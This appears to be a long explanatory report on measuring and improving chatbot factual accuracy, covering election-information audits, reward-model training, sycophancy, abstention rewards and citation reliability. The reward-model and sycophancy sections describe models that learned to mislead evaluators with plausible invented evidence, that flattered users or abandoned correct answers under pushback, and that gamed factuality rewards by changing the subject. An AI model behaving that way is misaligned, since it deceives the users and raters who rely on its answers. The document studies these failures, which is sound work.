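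Hedging can also be a mistake. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test of much older models in which Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue". Proof News classed this answer as misleading because several official reviews had upheld the result.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a study of automated fact-checkers, used four models to flag doubtful labels in existing tests. Researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand, corrected the clear errors, and moved the ambiguous cases into a separate set instead of forcing a verdict on them. This seems the most honest way to treat disputed questions, but it removes from the main score the questions on which people most need careful answers.

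### Grading real conversations claim by claim

Nobody can write an answer key in advance for everything people ask a chatbot. To measure accuracy in ordinary use, developers have a second model split each answer into separate claims and check them against the web. For example, the reply "The deadline is 24 October, ten days before the election, and you can register online" contains three claims. The second model might find two true and one false, whereas grading with an answer key would give the whole reply a single mark.

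OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives a well-documented early example of using a model to check facts. The company's o3 model listed every relevant factual claim in each reply to questions from two public tests that call for long answers. A second copy of o3, with web access, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

OpenAI also ran a web-connected grader on questions representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found errors in 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's slower "thinking" version and in 12.7% of those made by o3, its predecessor. It found at least one major error in 4.8% of the thinking version's answers and 22.0% of o3's. It also found errors in 9.6% of the claims made by the faster version of GPT-5 and 12.9% of those made by GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all four.

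To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. The company reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people. That may well be true, since people miss things when they check facts quickly, but the developer itself decided who was right in the disputed cases.

A disagreement on one claim in four is also large compared with the models' error rates, which run from 4.5% to 12.9%. A grader that marked every claim true would agree with a perfect fact-checker on 87% to 95% of these models' claims. Unless OpenAI's sample had an unusually large share of doubtful claims, 75% agreement is too low to establish that GPT-5's true error rate was 4.5% rather than, say, 8%. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because the same grader judged them all and the gap between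 GPT-5 and o3 was wide.

Automated graders can be unreliable even when they are given an answer key. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same SimpleQA answers ten times each, with increased randomness, and read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. In one case, the key's answer was that an astronomer classified 200 stars an hour, and the chatbot had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another question asked how many years a television character had worked in his department. The key's answer was seven, but the chatbot replied that the series gives no exact figure and that he had been there a very long time. The grader's verdicts varied on whether this counted as an attempt to answer. In response, Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions to include explicit ranges for numbers.

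### What outside auditors found

Full Fact's team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, they scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political subjects. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses included old information presented as current and missing caveats about the four nations of the UK. In one case, a model failed to give a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily shows how answers change, which a single round of testing can't do.

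The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international studies of how AI chatbots answer news questions, testing ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account of the project by the German broadcaster DW. The EBU (2025) reported in October that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

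Those figures are now more than a year old, and there were signs of improvement even then. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that 51% of answers had significant problems in the BBC's test in February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The graders were professionals who know the news well, but they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience.

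De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 replies from six chatbots in June 2026, including 1,800 to ordinary voting questions, half in English and half in Spanish. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded the replies by hand. Of the English replies, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% had the right core answer but left out something important, and 12% were outdated or plainly wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Several replies wrongly suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, though doing so can be a crime in some states.

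GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 English questions once, which gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of error of about five points either way, so its lead over Gemini could be chance. The gap between those two and the other four is too large to be chance. In Spanish, only 55% of replies were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Most of the decline from English came from omissions. Replies without citations did especially badly, probably because the model hadn't searched the web, and only a third of them were complete.

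The seven-chatbot project for Innovating for the Public Good found a similar overall error rate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises McQue's NPR story about the project, published the day before the election. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors.

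In one example, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted those dates could still have registered in person on Election Day, but only if they knew this was allowed.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and website responses and found them similar. In its statement, Microsoft did not dispute the figure for Copilot and said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

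### Why the error rates differ

Much of the spread in results comes from how each test defines an error. Four tests published both a broad and a narrow count of errors for the same answers. In one of them, a May 2026 study, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the study's results for questions about elections.

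| Test | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | 45% had any significant problem | 20% had major inaccuracies |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting, English | 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong | 12% were outdated or wrong |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting | 13.9% were outdated or wrong | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% had a factual error |

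In each test the broad count is more than twice the narrow one. Similar labels can also reflect different standards. De la Fuente and colleagues treat all the outdated or wrong answers they found as potentially misleading to voters, while Innovating for the Public Good puts fewer than half of those it found in that category. Headline figures of 90% and 6% could therefore describe chatbots of about the same quality.

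A chatbot's measured error rate also depends on whether the auditor counts wrong claims or answers with at least one wrong claim. If 5% of its claims are wrong, each answer contains eight claims, and the errors are spread at random, about 34% of its answers (1 − 0.95⁸) will contain an error.

The choice of questions can matter even more. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5's thinking version answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without web access, but only 4.5% of its claims were wrong in ordinary conversations with web access. SimpleQA was designed to test obscure facts, which most users aren't looking for. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or a history of controversy, and warn against reading their results as a national average.

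Small changes in wording also affect the results. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mailed ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 replies mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

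Developers also change their products faster than auditors publish. ISD collected answers in June and published them in September, and partnerships between AI companies and election groups might have improved the replies by then. Results can also vary without an update. The same model sometimes got a rule right in one answer and wrong in another, and ISD asked each question only once.

Anthropic's objection about the API applies to more than one audit. ISD used developer interfaces for five of its six chatbots and typed its questions into Meta's by hand, because Meta offered no comparable access. A developer interface may lack the consumer app's system prompt and election safeguards. An auditor who uses one can easily collect thousands of answers, but may be testing a product that voters never see. According to CyberScoop, the States United Democracy Center instead gathered nearly a thousand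 answers from users of free ChatGPT and Google's AI search in six swing states. Some of the Google accounts had a history of visiting websites sceptical of elections. This method is closer to real use but harder to carry out on a large scale.

If 12% of chatbot answers are outdated or wrong, a voter deciding whether to use something else also needs to know how often people go wrong when they use a search engine or phone a county office. ISD's study of 150 questions has no such comparison. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tested models' knowledge of British public health guidance, also tested people. The researchers drew 600 questions at random and divided them among five people who had not reviewed them before. They kept the questions that reviewers had judged invalid, because the models had been tested on those too.

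## Human approval as a stand-in for truth

When there is no answer key, developers can still train a chatbot on what people prefer. This makes the chatbot more accurate only if raters tend to prefer the true answer, and they often can't tell which answer is true.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model has to turn raters' choices into scores. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics for paired contests. For two answers, A and B, to the same question:

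P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks A over B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%.

Training reduces the reward model's *loss*, which is −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), averaged over all the comparisons. This formula includes which answer the rater chose but not whether it is true. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 88%, the loss for that comparison is 0.13. If it gave that choice only 12%, the loss is 2.1, and training shifts the scores a good deal.

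The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize its average score minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot could start producing strange text that happens to score well. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, it multiplies the original model's odds of giving answer A rather than B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β), where r is the score.

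Suppose a hundred raters compare two answers about New York's registration deadline. Answer A confidently gives the wrong date: "The deadline is 9 October, 25 days before the election." Answer B gives the right date with a hedge: "I think it's 24 October, but please check with your county board." Twenty raters know the rule and pick B. The other 80 can't check, and 56 of them pick A because it sounds more knowledgeable. A wins by 56 to 44, so the best-fitting score gap is ln(56/44), or about 0.24 points in favour of the wrong date.

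Training the chatbot on these scores then turns a narrow majority of raters for A into a large majority of answers. Suppose the chatbot originally gave B twice as often as A, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of A by e^2.4, about 11, so the wrong date goes from a third of the answers to about 85%. If 29 of the hundred raters had known the rule, and the rest had split in the same proportions, most would have chosen B.

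### What raters miss

The early evidence that raters behave this way comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did, so training a chatbot on such scores would encourage it to guess.

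The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledged that their labels weren't strictly unbiased, but the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores is large enough to take seriously.

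Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effect of training a model on judgements like these. Their model, built on Llama 2, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained on human feedback, using a reward model made for this task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at keeping a bad argument consistent.

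These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model got no passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

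Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. They used a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, as in the second of Wen and colleagues' two settings. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the passages.

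Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long sources either. Their critics pointed out that the paper never mentions this. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or the setting that produced the 42.9% and 58.5%, and they accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The rise of nearly 16 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary human feedback training. The two experiments are easy to reconcile, because training taught accuracy when the reward model had the evidence and persuasion when it didn't.

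### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which people sometimes rated the same reply more than once. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, another person rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

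These are extreme cases. In the first dataset, when the same person rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They studied taste and harm, not facts, but a rater who can't check a date has about as little to base a score on as someone rating a greeting.

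Random ratings alone would do limited damage. If another hundred raters in the New York example chose by coin toss, the vote would on average be 106 to 94, which halves the score gap without changing the winner. Ratings that lean one way are a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in the second dataset scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. It is still unknown whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

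### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of approval as a training signal happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

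OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data had probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of this data from that of the other changes, so the evidence doesn't show that the data caused the whole episode, as is commonly claimed.

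Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the positive results. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' approval, which the new signal had trained the model to win.

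OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

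The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including hallucination, block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Chatbots are still sycophantic, but they don't seem to be getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which gave users 63% more arguments for the option they were leaning towards than against it.

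In that experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or what to forecast for the stock market. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic adviser to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Slanted advice can still contain useful information, and regular users may have learned to discount the flattery.

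Accuracy falls further when the user pushes back. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and repeatedly challenged its answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Without added instructions, 59.6% of the model's final answers were correct. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, and an instruction to agree with the user cut it to 8.7%. The model scored about the same with each prompt on a general knowledge test without pushback, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

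Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about policy questions, such as a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Nobody in the study rated the TruthfulQA answers, so the ratings don't show that people prefer false ones. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may simply have disliked its bluntness.

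Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate more sycophantic versions of a model above the default, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found such a version less useful and less enjoyable. Developers who train for approval therefore have little reason to make models more sycophantic than they are now, or to make them less sycophantic if users like accuracy-first models less.

Raters may also be getting too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. After learning from example conversations, but before preference training, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.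 Even the versions with only pre-training gave up correct answers under pressure in well over half of cases.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the text and example conversations they choose, as well as the ratings. Their findings are good evidence about those three models but weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because the three developers trained their models directly on fixed sets of answer pairs, without a separate reward model or a stream of user clicks.

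### Better raters

One remedy is to hire experts. They know more, but they also need time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced and had ten minutes per program, and their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training. The trained model's faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that the evaluators wrote. (The code also cut off some of the programming problems, so this figure may be inflated too.)

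A *rubric* lets a developer use an expert's time more efficiently. A physician lists what a good answer to a medical question must contain, such as a warning about a drug interaction, and a grader model checks each answer against the list. A confident tone alone doesn't raise the score. But like any answer key, a rubric can be wrong or out of date. It also covers only what its writer thought of, so an answer could include every item on the list and still contain a dangerous error that the list doesn't cover.

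Another remedy is to let raters search the web. If 80 of the hundred raters in the New York example could find the county's election calendar, and the other 20 split as before, the right date would win 86 to 14. The closest experimental support is Chandna and colleagues' result when they gave the reward model the passage it had been missing. But raters also need time to use the evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage, but they couldn't have read its roughly 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes. Raters who search may also find an old page with the 25-day rule.

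### Rewards from checked claims

Developers can also base the factual part of the reward on claim-by-claim grading instead of a rater's judgment. If the reward is simply the share of claims that are correct, the chatbot learns to say very little, because an answer whose only claim is true scores 100%, while an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 90%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this and then into a second loophole. When they asked one early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

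reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail, though each further fact adds less. The third part discourages changing the subject through W, which is 1 if a judging model rates the answer better than the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third parts.

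Across six tests, this training cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct facts by 23%. The judging model still preferred the new answers to the original model's more than half the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the answers less detailed or helpful. However, Chen and colleagues measured the result with a slower version of the claim checker used in training, so any errors it tends to miss would affect both the training and the measurement. The training also rewards claims that search results support, and those results can be wrong.

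More than one method faces a trade-off between detail and accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also checks claims against search results, calls the trade-off fundamental and tests several ways to counter it.

### Rewards for abstaining

The last remedy penalises wrong guesses in training as well as in tests. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer in a group is an abstention and the rest are wrong. A reward that only separates correct answers from everything else gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. With three levels, the abstention scores highest. If one of the answers is correct, that answer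 scores highest instead.

The figures below are for a small Llama model with retrieval, averaged over four sets of questions. Abstentions make up the remainder after right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

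The three-level reward improved on the original model on every measure. Compared with the reward for right answers only, it led to about 29 fewer wrong answers and about 8 fewer right ones per hundred questions. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The loss was heavier on the hardest set of questions, where right answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0%.

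The method can also fail during training. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed rewards of this kind, a model may start abstaining on nearly every question early on. Every answer in a group then earns the same reward of 0, so none is above average and the model stops learning. The size of the reward matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

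### The case for human feedback

Approval is a useful guide to truth where raters can check the answers, though critics of human feedback sometimes write as if the two were unrelated. The reward model that Chandna and colleagues used had learned from ordinary people's preferences between chatbot answers, yet it raised accuracy from 49% to 72% once it had the passage. Even the clicks that OpenAI added in April 2025 are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's mistake was to give approval too much weight relative to its other signals.

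The automatic remedies also depend on someone having already settled what is correct. Wei and colleagues' reward needs an answer key, and Chen and colleagues' reward needs claims that a search can confirm. Neither helps much in judging whether a letter of condolence is kind or an explanation suits a ten-year-old. Even for factual questions, Chen and colleagues had to add a judgement of overall quality, because a list of true statements may not answer the question.

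The same is true of the New York voter. A claim checker can confirm that 24 October is the deadline and that a postmark rule may apply to mailed forms. A person should judge whether the second fact helps this voter or just confuses them, and can do so well once they know that both facts are true.

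## Citations and the choice of sources

A claim checker compares practice answers with search results during training. A reader can check a finished answer in much the same way by opening its links. This only helps if the linked pages state what the answer claims and are correct.

### How a link gets beside a claim

If someone asks a chatbot, "Can I still register to vote in New York?" and the model's search query leaves out the year, pages about earlier elections may rank above current ones. The search engine ranks pages by how well they seem to match the query and by signs of quality, such as how many other sites link to them. It doesn't check whether the registration deadline on a page matches the law.

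Whole pages are often too long to use, so the program usually picks out passages and can leave out important context. If a voting guide has "All dates are for 2025" at the top and the deadline further down, the program may select only the deadline. When the model writes its answer, it can also add claims from its training, and these look the same to the reader as claims taken from a page.

Developers attach links in several ways. Some give each passage a number. The model writes that number after a sentence, and the software turns it into a link. The link always leads to a page the program fetched, though the model may write the wrong number. Other developers let the model write the web address itself, one token at a time, so it can produce a plausible address that doesn't exist.

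A developer can also have a separate program search for a page to match each sentence of the finished text. The chatbot didn't use these pages to write its answer, but the search can still be a useful check if the program flags sentences for which it finds no match. A program that always links to the closest match will also put links beside false sentences.

### Citation recall and citation precision

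*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that researchers still use. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the claim they are attached to. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim and expected a citation for every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

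Here is how the two measures work for an imaginary four-sentence answer to the New York question:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline to register for the 3 November election is 24 October. | County election calendar, which gives the date; county home page, which doesn't | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| A mailed form must arrive by 24 October with a postmark no later than 19 October. | County notice, which gives the arrival date; summary of state law, which gives the postmark rule | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
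| You can also register online. | List of polling places, which doesn't mention registration | No | 0 of 1 |
| You don't have to join a party. | None | No | None to count |

The citations support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The second sentence illustrates the rule that a page supporting only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

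A developer can easily improve precision or recall alone without helping the reader much. Deleting the two useless links would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Attaching dozens of pages to every sentence would probably raise recall, but precision would fall sharply and nobody would read the pages. Both measure only whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether the answer is true.

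In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some products copied their sources closely, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. With only four products, that pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the results for all four are now out of date.

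### Links to pages that don't exist

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't state the claim, or states it but is wrong. A reader can detect an invented source by clicking the link, but has to read the page to detect an unsupported claim and needs other evidence to detect a wrong source.

Invented links were common in early 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight chatbots with web search an excerpt from each article, and asked them to identify its headline, publisher, date and web address. This should have been easy, because the researchers had chosen excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

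The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the centre's March 2025 account of the test in CJR. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary questions, because few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. Newer products have also replaced those tested.

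A larger study separates invented links from links to pages that have since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten products of 2025. If a link didn't work, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each product's links were invented. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a few of these pages may have existed.

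The failures also suggest how each product attaches links. For four OpenAI models with web search, the archive had no copy of any dead page, as one would expect if the models wrote the addresses themselves. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed, so the agent probably found them in an outdated search index.

Research agents run many searches and write long reports with dozens of links. Rao and colleagues found that the two agents they tested invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler search products. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for the simpler products. With only two agents tested and such different results, the study provides little evidence about research agents in general.

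Invented links are also the easiest of these failures to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. Before revision, 4.9% to 16.0% of links were dead, depending on the model. Afterwards, 0.4% to 1.8% still looked invented, although the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

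### Pages that don't support the claim

The largest recent study of this problem concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those that began with a question word. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

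The study found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but its own source explained that the mission would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98.

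The true rate of unsupported claims could be higher or lower. The researchers didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, so they counted claims from those pages as unsupported. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could fetch the page. On the other hand, the researchers counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The median overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open several to find the right one.

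Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, got a much worse result. At the request of the *New York Times*, it searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of obscure factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess gave the correct answer, but their sources supported only 67% of their claims. Just 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

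The two studies disagree partly because they checked different text. Links in AI Overviews usually lead to a fragment of a page. Oumi compared claims only with that fragment, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page, so a claim that appears two paragraphs below the fragment would fail only Oumi's test. Oumi's questions were also harder, and it judged support with its own unreleased model, HallOumi++. Even so, the studies nearly agree on the share of overviews with support for every claim, which Xu and colleagues put at 41.9%.

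The overviews also became more accurate but less well supported. Oumi ran its test in October 2025, when overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February, after the switch to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from roughly 54% to 40%.

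One possible reason is that a stronger model learned more of the answers in training and depends less on the pages. Oumi suggests another, that models which reason before answering may hallucinate more. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both criticisms are fair. Errors in the answer key would affect the accuracy figures but not the support figures, which don't depend on the key.

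Google also told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and combine the results of related searches. That could explain why a claim without a supporting link is true, but readers can check it only against the pages that the overview cites.

In research agents, some models search and take notes, and a coordinating model, the *orchestrator*, combines their work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems. In the system with a smaller model, hallucinations entered at every stage. In the two with stronger models, the main problem was the orchestrator's citations. A developer of a strong system might therefore gain more from keeping each claim attached to its source than from improving how the agents read pages.

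### What readers do with citations

AI Overviews make people less likely to leave the results page. In a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%, but users were no more satisfied. These figures suggest that many readers take the summary as the answer, though they don't measure how often people open the citations.

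Citations can still influence people who never open them. In 2025, a Berkeley team ran Search Arena, a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The team collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Search Arena*). They analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that developers use to build reward models, and added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations.

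People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and they apparently gave nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. In either case, a one-unit advantage on the study's scale raises an answer's chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%.

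Miroyan and colleagues call this a correlation. Answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, and nobody tested the effect of adding irrelevant links to otherwise identical answers. The finding is still worrying for developers who train models on users' votes, because the reward model could learn to give higher scores to answers with links, whether or not those links support anything.

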